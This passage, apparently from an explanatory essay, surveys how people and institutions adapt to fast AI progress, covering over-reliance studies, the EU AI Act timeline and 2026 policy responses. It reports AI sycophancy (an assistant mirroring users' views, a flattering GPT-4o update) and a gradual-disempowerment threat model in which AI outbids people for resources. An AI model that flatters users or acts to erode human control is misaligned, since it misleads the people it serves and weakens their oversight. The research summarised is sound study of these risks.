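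The first view is more convincing about the facts, and the second about what to do with them. The brother and sister have good reason to accept a well-tested estimate of their mother's risk of another fall, as they would a doctor's. But she has a better claim than any adviser to decide, while she still can, how much risk she may run to live at home. The children should also ask the AI for its reasons, as a defender of deference might suggest, but once they have weighed those reasons and found them good, they are no longer deferring.

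If they do choose a home, they might ask an AI agent to find one and keep the cost down. That instruction works like Köbis and colleagues' dial, because it lets them save money without deciding what their mother will have to give up. They would do better to list the compromises they would accept, such as a smaller room or a longer drive, and those they would not.

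## Can institutions change fast enough?

The brother and sister can take a few more weeks to decide about their mother. Governments, courts and schools usually need much longer to adapt, as in the cultural lag Ogburn described. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people still deliberate at about their current speed.

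### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Each year, AI developers get roughly ten times as much work out of the same computing power, and the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends last, they multiply to give about 25-fold annual growth in AI's total research effort.

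This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But suppose AI's contribution grows to match that of all human researchers combined, so that each contributes one unit. A year later, humans contribute about 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown thirteenfold, from 2 units to about 26.

A thirteenfold increase in research effort produces less than a thirteenfold increase in technology, because many experiments can't be hurried. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics. In the February 2025 interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, the host Rob Wiblin guessed that pure mathematics might flourish very soon, and he was right. But proofs don't require factories or clinical trials, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence that medicine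 or manufacturing will speed up as much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what tenfold speed could mean for political decisions by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis lasted 13 days. At ten times the speed, it would last about 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

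The danger comes from technology speeding up while thought doesn't. If everything sped up equally, nothing would change, because Kennedy would also think ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore imagine instead that technology develops as it really did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The Cuban missile crisis is a slightly misleading example, because AI that speeds up research would not make ships sail ten times faster, and a similar crisis could still last 13 days. But new weapons would arrive more often, and leaders would have less time to learn from one crisis before the next. In 1962, one of the Soviet leader's messages took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. Eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. If dangerous crises came every few months, a second one might start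 before the governments had installed the line.

### Do institutions have a fixed speed?

In the interview MacAskill said that human institutions "don't speed up". The paper says more cautiously that many institutions have rigid schedules and that AI advisers might help. Its example is the American drug regulator, the FDA. In 2020 the agency held a key meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

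The same example counts against the claim when stated without qualification. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use the day after that meeting, three weeks after the companies had applied. Its standard review of a new vaccine takes about ten months, so it moved more than ten times faster than usual. This was possible partly because an emergency authorisation requires less than full approval, which came the following August, and partly because thousands of people were dying every day and nearly everyone agreed it was an emergency. People are unlikely to agree as widely that a chatbot slowly weakening students' algebra is an emergency.

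AI could also do some of an institution's work. Suppose a regulator needs 24 months to make a rule: 12 for research and drafting, 6 for fixed notice periods, and 6 for public argument and the final decision. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, they take 1.2 months and the whole rule takes 13.2, which is not quite twice as fast. If the legislature also cuts the notice periods to one month, the rule takes 8.2 months. To keep up with a tenfold acceleration, the regulator would have to finish in 2.4 months, but public argument and the final decision would still take 6.

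These numbers are invented, but whichever step stays slow will limit how fast the whole process can move. Public argument is also the step most worth protecting, because it gives the people who will be bound by the rule a chance to point out its flaws. An AI system can summarise ten thousand comments overnight, but officials still have to make up their own minds about them, unless they hand that judgement to AI too.

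Institutions don't need a new rule for every invention. A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause covers products nobody has thought of yet. Governments can also debate in advance what they will do in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger, such as the point when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that nobody has to argue about whether the rapid change has begun. Such advance planning works only for problems someone has foreseen.

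### Too early to know, too late to steer

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government could still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because people and businesses have come to depend on the technology (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

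Regulation since then has gone better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering several decades of cases, finds that regulators have often done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of engine still emits gases whose effects chemists already understand. Regulators have also done well with airliners and, more controversially, nuclear power stations. Nobody can predict every way these might fail, but a fairly small number of expert organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection.

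Regulators have had more trouble where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, as with smartphones and teenagers. They have also struggled where one name covers many different things, and the article gives AI as one example. Over-reliance on AI, loss of skill and attachment to AI all depend on how people respond, so a developer can't find them by inspecting a model before release.

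With AI, a developer may replace a model while researchers are still measuring its effects, a difficulty that Collingridge did not have to consider. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, came out more than three years after the clinics had started using AI. On the other hand, developers can correct software far more easily than carmakers can correct cars. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. People's habits and firms' staffing are harder to reverse, and a law firm that has trained no junior lawyers for eight years would need years to train new ones.

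Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct and other options open, for instance by relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma much more often than they engage with this advice. For AI, following the advice would mean that a hospital keeps enough doctors who can read scans unaided, and that an education ministry tries an AI tutor in some schools before buying it for all of them. Both cost money every year and may look wasteful until something goes wrong.

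### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union tried to regulate early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such rules during negotiations. The Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets a loan.

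The dates below come from EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws; the Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the member governments; and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 13 June 2024 | EU signs the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force, with its duties to follow in stages |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes amendments, including a delay |
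| 27 July 2026 | Amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The first high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act will apply more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. The EU took over three years to agree on the Act. It later took about eight months to postpone part of it, finishing six days before the original deadline. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

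Slow legislators were only part of the problem. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, which set out in detail how companies can comply, and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

The EU postponed only part of the AI Act. The law firm Steptoe notes that the bans on certain AI practices and the duties for general-purpose models already applied, and that most transparency duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026. The amendments also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, a harm that had spread while the Act was in force.

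One of the postponed rules addresses the failures of checking that psychologists have studied since the 1980s. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's article on human oversight, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

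Awareness is a weak remedy, though. Planted errors still lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan, who had all trained in evaluating AI output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. If a hospital gives a radiologist twice as many scans to read because she now has AI, a warning from the software company won't give her more time to check. The Act does require organisations that use these systems to assign trained and competent people, but those people can still have too much work to check the output properly.

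Inspectors may also find it hard to tell whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has set clear standards for judging whether oversight is "effective" or whether overseers recognise their own bias. An inspector could use the researchers' method of planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch. A company that had only told its staff about automation bias would probably do badly on this test.

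The amendments also weakened a duty that applied far beyond high-risk systems. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had enough "AI literacy". Companies now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU's reasons mostly concern the burden on companies, especially small ones, and include no finding on whether the training had made people better at judging AI.

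### Faster responses in 2026

Smaller bodies have moved much faster. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, one of the fields where AI has advanced most quickly. Its organisers explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, they limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

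The video rule is clever because it requires something close to the author's own understanding, which AI use may have weakened. But an author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions. The organisers call the rules experimental, and the results so far reveal little about understanding. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The number doubled despite the limit, although it might have grown more without one.

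Schools acted quickly too. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. New York had also blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and reversed that decision in May. A district that can reverse a decision within months is at least following Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable.

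It is unclear whether the bans help students learn. The Turkish experiment supports banning ordinary chatbots, but not those that only give hints. A complete ban removes both kinds, and students can still copy answers at home. The districts would learn much more by lifting the ban in some randomly chosen schools first, and comparing supervised test results with those of the other schools a year later, than by lifting it everywhere at once.

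National governments have moved quickly where companies agreed to cooperate. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

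Three months from signature to first deadline is very fast compared with the AI Act. But an auditor who starts on 31 December may have to work for a month without minimum standards to audit against, and meeting the deadline shows only that a company has hired an auditor. The audit's value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to inspect and publish, and on what happens to a company that ignores the findings.

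Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, a month before the last of the EU's postponed dates.

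The faster bodies had fewer people to persuade. A computer scientist who dislikes STOC's rules can submit to another conference, and the six companies chose to sign the accord. A law passed by Congress would bind even companies that object, and enough members have to be won over to pass it. A legislature also takes longer to correct a mistake, so it has some reason to act more slowly than a conference committee.

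### When institutions no longer need people

Even an institution that adapts quickly may adapt in ways that are bad for people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its own societies without any AI system seizing power, because institutions that needed people less would serve them less.

On their account, institutions now serve people for two reasons. People influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work, so a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI takes over most of the work, this second reason disappears and people's influence weakens too. Strikes have little force when employers can replace strikers with software, and people without wages have little to spend. A state funded mainly by taxes on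 AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

AI can displace human judgement without anyone intending it. A firm whose managers review every decision may lose business to a firm that lets AI decide in seconds. The winning firm can then spend some of its profits lobbying for laws that suit it, which makes further displacement easier. People may also stop learning skills because they expect AI to take them over, and employers may stop paying for training, which makes that outcome more likely.

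Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, which increasingly serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

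One reply is that governments already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners pay little income tax in most countries, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still run on other people's work, and that no one has seen a state that could do without nearly everyone's. This is fair, but it also means that history offers no direct test of their central claim. The nearest comparison may be states that rely on oil revenue. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a state with income from elsewhere can stay representative if its institutions are already strong, although Norway still needs its citizens to work.

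People might also use AI to defend their interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse take gradual disempowerment seriously as one danger among many, but they expect AI to help people negotiate agreements that are now too difficult or expensive to reach. Voters who see their influence shrinking could try to agree on limits before they lose the power to impose them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would happen in time, because firms that profit from replacing people would be influencing the same voters.

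*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted throughout. That assumption is questionable, because consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If millions of people lost their wages, companies would lose customers, governments would face furious voters, and investment in AI might fall. Such a crisis, though painful, could interrupt the process long before people became powerless.

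The share of income that goes to workers is one early sign to watch. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American output and say it has stayed remarkably stable for over a century. In December 2026 the International Business Times reported, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a ten-point fall. Employees' share had also been drifting down for decades before chatbots came into use. The decline is consistent with the first step of the argument, but workers can receive a smaller share of income in a country where elections still change the government.

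### What experts expect

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on an Elon University survey of technology experts, 386 of whom answered at least one question between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in society within ten years. When asked how resilient people would be to that change, 45% said only "a little" or "not at all", while about half expected people to be somewhat to very resilient.

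Anderson and Rainie call the exercise non-scientific because they did not choose the experts at random. They invited more than 4,000 people, and fewer than one in ten replied. Experts who were already worried, or who had something to sell, may have been more likely to reply, so the 45% can't be extended to experts in general. Knowing a lot about technology also doesn't make someone good at predicting how ordinary people will cope with it.

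Most respondents who wrote essays wanted institutions to take the lead because they thought individual grit would not be enough. Some were much more hopeful about people's ability to adapt. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, predicted that "this will be our finest moment" and that people would cope as they had with earlier upheavals.

The split between the two halves is hard to interpret because "resilient" is ambiguous. Many essayists expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and feel no need for resilience. An expert who believed that could have answered "not at all", because people will give in, or "very", because they won't mind.

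## What helps people rely on AI well?

It is hard to test whether people are "resilient" to AI. It is easier to test whether they rely on it appropriately, at least on questions with right answers. People can fail by accepting the AI's wrong answers or by rejecting its correct ones.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
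| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A remedy can reduce over-reliance on AI and still make decisions worse. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions for an insurance clerk, 90 of them correctly. She accepts 81 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so she judges 83 answers correctly. Then her employer puts up posters about the dangers of AI, which make her warier of all its answers. She now accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, so she judges only 67 correctly. A researcher who counted only accepted errors would report that the posters had cut over-reliance by a quarter. But she also rejects 18 more right answers, so the posters help only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

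According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies for inappropriate reliance on AI either make people consider the evidence for themselves or show them how the AI works and how reliable it is, often with an explanation. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, not by how much they said they trusted the AI. The remedies helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

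### Explanations

If an AI gives its reasons, people should be able to notice when the reasons are bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on 1,626 people recruited online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

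On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. The explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The same happened with the logic questions, even though a person had written the explanations for them.

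The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to a human reader. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's silly errors and stopped taking its reasons seriously.

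The confidence figure helped as much as the explanations and was much quicker to read. But it helps only if it is accurate, meaning that answers the AI is 90% sure of are right about nine times in ten. The model's own figures for the reviews were poor, so the researchers had to correct them first.

Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, but checking a paragraph about why a contract clause is safe usually means reading the contract.

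Links to sources may be more useful than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports earlier research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while clickable sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The sources probably need to be good, because the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

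### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes users think before they accept an AI's output. Medicine used similar devices before AI, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute that would taste similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three meals in four.

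Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they made their own choice before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The three designs did about equally well, so the table combines their results.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
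| AI wrong: person picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: person picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the number of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Forcing barely changed accuracy over all the meals, which suggests that it led to fewer right answers when the AI was right. The averages imply that people with forcing were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. On those figures, forcing increases the total number of right answers only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This is a rough estimate from small differences, but today's best models are wrong less often than that on most everyday questions, which is a reason to reserve forcing for decisions where an error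 would be serious.

The researchers also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. That was true when they counted an answer as right only if the person both spotted the right ingredient and chose the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the others. But the two groups gained almost equally in spotting the right ingredient.

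Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on those judgements.

Much AI use today is also very different from picking an ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-produced plans and drafts for writing tasks such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. In three of the five tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as omitting an essential step, and the draft repeated it. Before giving a final opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

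Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who answered it accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only against the what-if group, which accepted the most, and not against people who just clicked "Proceed". In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who got the assumptions question were *less* likely to judge the work correctly than people who got none. That analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, although the raw results show that they were harder. Someone may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

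*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tested most remedies on decisions with correct and incorrect choices, and much less on work such as writing, where people want to keep their flow. One of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process". Forcing functions are meant to interrupt people, but an interruption is useful only if the person was about to make a mistake.

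### AI that gives less advice

An AI could also interrupt less and leave more decisions to people, for example by suspending judgement on some questions. Suppose it would get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and it declines to answer 15, including 6 of those 10. Then only 4 of its 85 answers are wrong, or about 5% instead of 10%, but it also withholds nine answers that would have been right. If it chose the 15 at random, its answers would be no more reliable on average, so the value of declining depends on how well the AI can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

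Whether withholding AI advice helps also depends on how people react. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. For some, the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle decisions and displayed "No advice available". The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

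People who considered themselves good with money switched 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes held back advice, and 38.2% if it had always given it. Everyone else switched slightly less often if it had held back (68.1% against 73.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The self-rated experts who got advice on every decision grew tired of it. Those who got a break grew neither tired of the advice nor keener on the AI, and they reported less mental effort.

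This is encouraging for experts who ignore good advice, but the advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps anyone reject bad advice. The AI abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. A real system that did this would be misleading its users. The group with constant advice also sometimes got a recommendation to swap one good option for an equally good one, which could be frustrating, but the researchers found no sign that such disagreements caused the decline.

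An AI can also point out that a decision matters without recommending anything. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of help with recommendations in an experiment at INSEAD and the Wharton School. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles, played full games. In some games the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments, in others it only alerted the player that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

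Players who were shown the best move played better at that moment, but on the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer. Players who were only alerted that a good move existed improved less at the critical moment but played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, the alerts delivered over 70% of the benefit of the recommendations. Weaker players benefited less from them, presumably because an alert doesn't help someone who can't find the move.

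Poulidis and colleagues think the recommendations interrupted the players' own thinking and reduced their effort. Another possible explanation is that the recommended moves led to positions the players couldn't handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong chess program selects moves assuming perfect play afterwards, which people may not manage. An amateur who follows the program into a sharp position she doesn't understand may play badly however hard she thinks. That would also explain why players took longer. On either explanation, advice is less useful to someone who has to carry on alone from a position she would not have chosen. A manager who adopts an AI's negotiating strategy and then has to negotiate alone has the same problem.

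If an AI reliably flags critical moments, people may stop looking for them and miss any that it fails to flag. A chess experiment is unlikely to expose this weakness of alerts, because chess programs are much better at spotting critical moments than an AI is likely to be in, say, a child protection case.

### Can people learn it?

People can take what they learn in training from one AI system to the next. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a short workshop for middle-school students, who then solved science problems with a chatbot. They were less willing to accept vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions than students who had not attended. They also did modestly better on the problems, though scores were low in both groups. The researchers caution that the results don't show lasting learning.

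In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), adults learned how AI models work by playing the part of one during its training. They later rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group. That is a fair-sized difference, but the ratings measure what people believe about their skills. Someone who overestimates her ability to catch an AI's mistakes may be worse off than someone who knows she can't catch them. Even after training, the doctors in Pakistan were still sometimes misled by planted errors.

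More specific training may do better. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to mirror what they had told it. Training in prompt writing reduced the mirroring and improved the advice, but didn't eliminate the problem.

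This result complicates the advice to think before consulting an AI. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could safely decide first because their AI's advice did not depend on what they had decided. A user's stated opinion can influence a chatbot's advice, so someone who wants an independent opinion from it should decide first and then ask without revealing her answer.

Buçinca and colleagues also cite medical evidence that prompting doctors at the moment of decision improves diagnosis more than courses about bias do. That makes sense, since a doctor can know about automation bias and still not think of it when busy.

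### Friction costs time

A chatbot that held back every answer for 30 seconds would make someone who asked 50 questions a day wait 25 minutes. Most of those answers would be right, so most of the waiting would achieve nothing. People can also be poor judges of which designs help them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On average, though, they rated forcing designs only slightly lower. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they gave these designs 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for AI that showed its suggestion at once.

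Even a slight dislike of friction matters to a company that sells AI, because customers can switch to a competitor whose product doesn't make them wait. Companies therefore have a reason to remove friction even where it would help their users. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, however, pays for misdiagnoses as well as doctors' time. It could ask for forcing only on the few decisions where an error would be dangerous, though someone would still have to work out which decisions those are.

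### Do the benefits last?

Hardly any studies have checked whether what helps people rely on AI well in short experiments also helps over longer periods or among experienced people. The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Wolczynski and colleagues each took participants about 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues' took 13 to 16 minutes on average, and Ghosh and colleagues' took about an hour. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

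The effect of a forcing function could easily wear off. The first time a program asks a lawyer what assumptions lie behind a draft, she may think about it. By the two-hundredth time, she may have a stock answer ready, just as testers of Claude Code missed dangerous commands more often after approving dozens of harmless ones. The effect could also grow if she gets into the habit of asking herself the question without the program. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) offers tentative evidence for this. It describes a tool that asked people questions about a character they were interpreting but did not write for them. After losing the tool, participants gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 when asked whether they still recalled its style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions. These were self-reports, and nobody checked them against what participants actually did.

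The harms of AI use over longer periods are just as uncertain, and Liu and colleagues call for experiments on persistence that run over many sessions. The same experiments could test remedies. A firm could randomly assign teams to use an assistant with or without forcing for six months, plant a few harmless errors each week, and count how many each team caught at the beginning and end.

In August 2026, *AI Watchdog* reported no known test of forcing functions as a defence against manipulation over a long conversation with a chatbot. Most of the evidence also concerns questions with one right answer, so we can't infer much from it about relying on AI for decisions such as whether to forgive a brother.

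For now, some of the best evidence supports combining pay with immediate feedback, which improved results in both rows of the table for Shaw and Nave's participants. Outside experiments, though, people seldom get feedback within seconds.

### How would anyone know if people were adapting?

Surveys of AI literacy won't settle what helps people rely on AI well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, of which only three tested what people could do and the rest used self-reports.

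Testing people without AI shows whether they still know enough to check its work, but not whether they use it well. Peh and colleagues cite Riedl and Weidmann's finding that working well with AI is a distinct ability from working well alone. A good test therefore has to let people use AI for part of the time. But if the AI can do the whole task, a candidate who pastes in the question and copies out the reply will score as well as an expert.

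Examiners met a milder version of this problem with calculators. The American national assessment of school mathematics sorts its questions by whether a calculator is needed, makes no difference or has no use. But a calculator can't decide what to calculate, whereas an AI often can. Peh and colleagues use the term "AI floor" for the probability, *c*, that someone with none of the relevant skill passes a question by the cheapest available strategy, such as sending in the AI's own answer. If *F* is the probability that a candidate can do the human part of the task, her chance of passing is

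*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

When a candidate can pass a question by copying the AI's answer, the question reveals less about her own skill. The information it gives is multiplied by 1 − *c*/*P*, where *c* is the chance that copying works and *P* is her overall chance of passing. Suppose she has a 50% chance of doing the human part. If copying works 20% of the time, she has a 60% chance of passing, and the question gives two-thirds as much information as it would if copying never worked. If copying works 80% of the time, she has a 90% chance of passing and the question gives only a ninth as much, so an examiner would need nine such questions to learn as much as from one where copying never works.

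The floor, meaning the score someone can get by copying an AI's answers, rises as AI improves, so examiners have to measure it again whenever the model changes. Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulations and found that a current model could overcome many of the usual ways of making a task hard. Their own test, the SIAA Standard, worked better, and only one in 155 plain copiers passed in trials of the grading. They have not published its questions, and they acknowledge that they still need evidence that the test is valid.

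Their framework also covers checking, the skill that matters most for appropriate reliance. It uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer. It would show that the posters had made the insurance clerk more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Governments could use the same methods to find out whether a population is adapting. Every year, they could test a representative sample of people without AI, with AI, and with an AI whose answers contain planted errors. If scores with AI rose while unaided scores fell and people missed more of the planted errors, they would be getting more done with AI but losing the ability to supervise it. If people caught more of the errors and still accepted the right answers, they would be learning to rely on AI well.

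If these tests used the newest model each year, scores could rise just because the model had improved. Using the same model every year would make the scores comparable, but eventually the test would measure how well people catch mistakes that current AI systems no longer make.

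## Should AI be slowed down, or can it help people catch up?

One argument for slowing AI down is that most knowledge about it would stay useful for longer, from tests of how well people catch its mistakes to a teacher's sense of which homework a chatbot can do. Another way to help people keep pace is to use AI to improve their own thinking, which has worked in some experiments.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

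On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far "superintelligence", AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they want to keep building more capable AI, which they credit with speeding up science and helping to find treatments for diseases. But they warn that people might be unable to control "something vastly beyond our understanding", even if it had exactly the aims its makers intended (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

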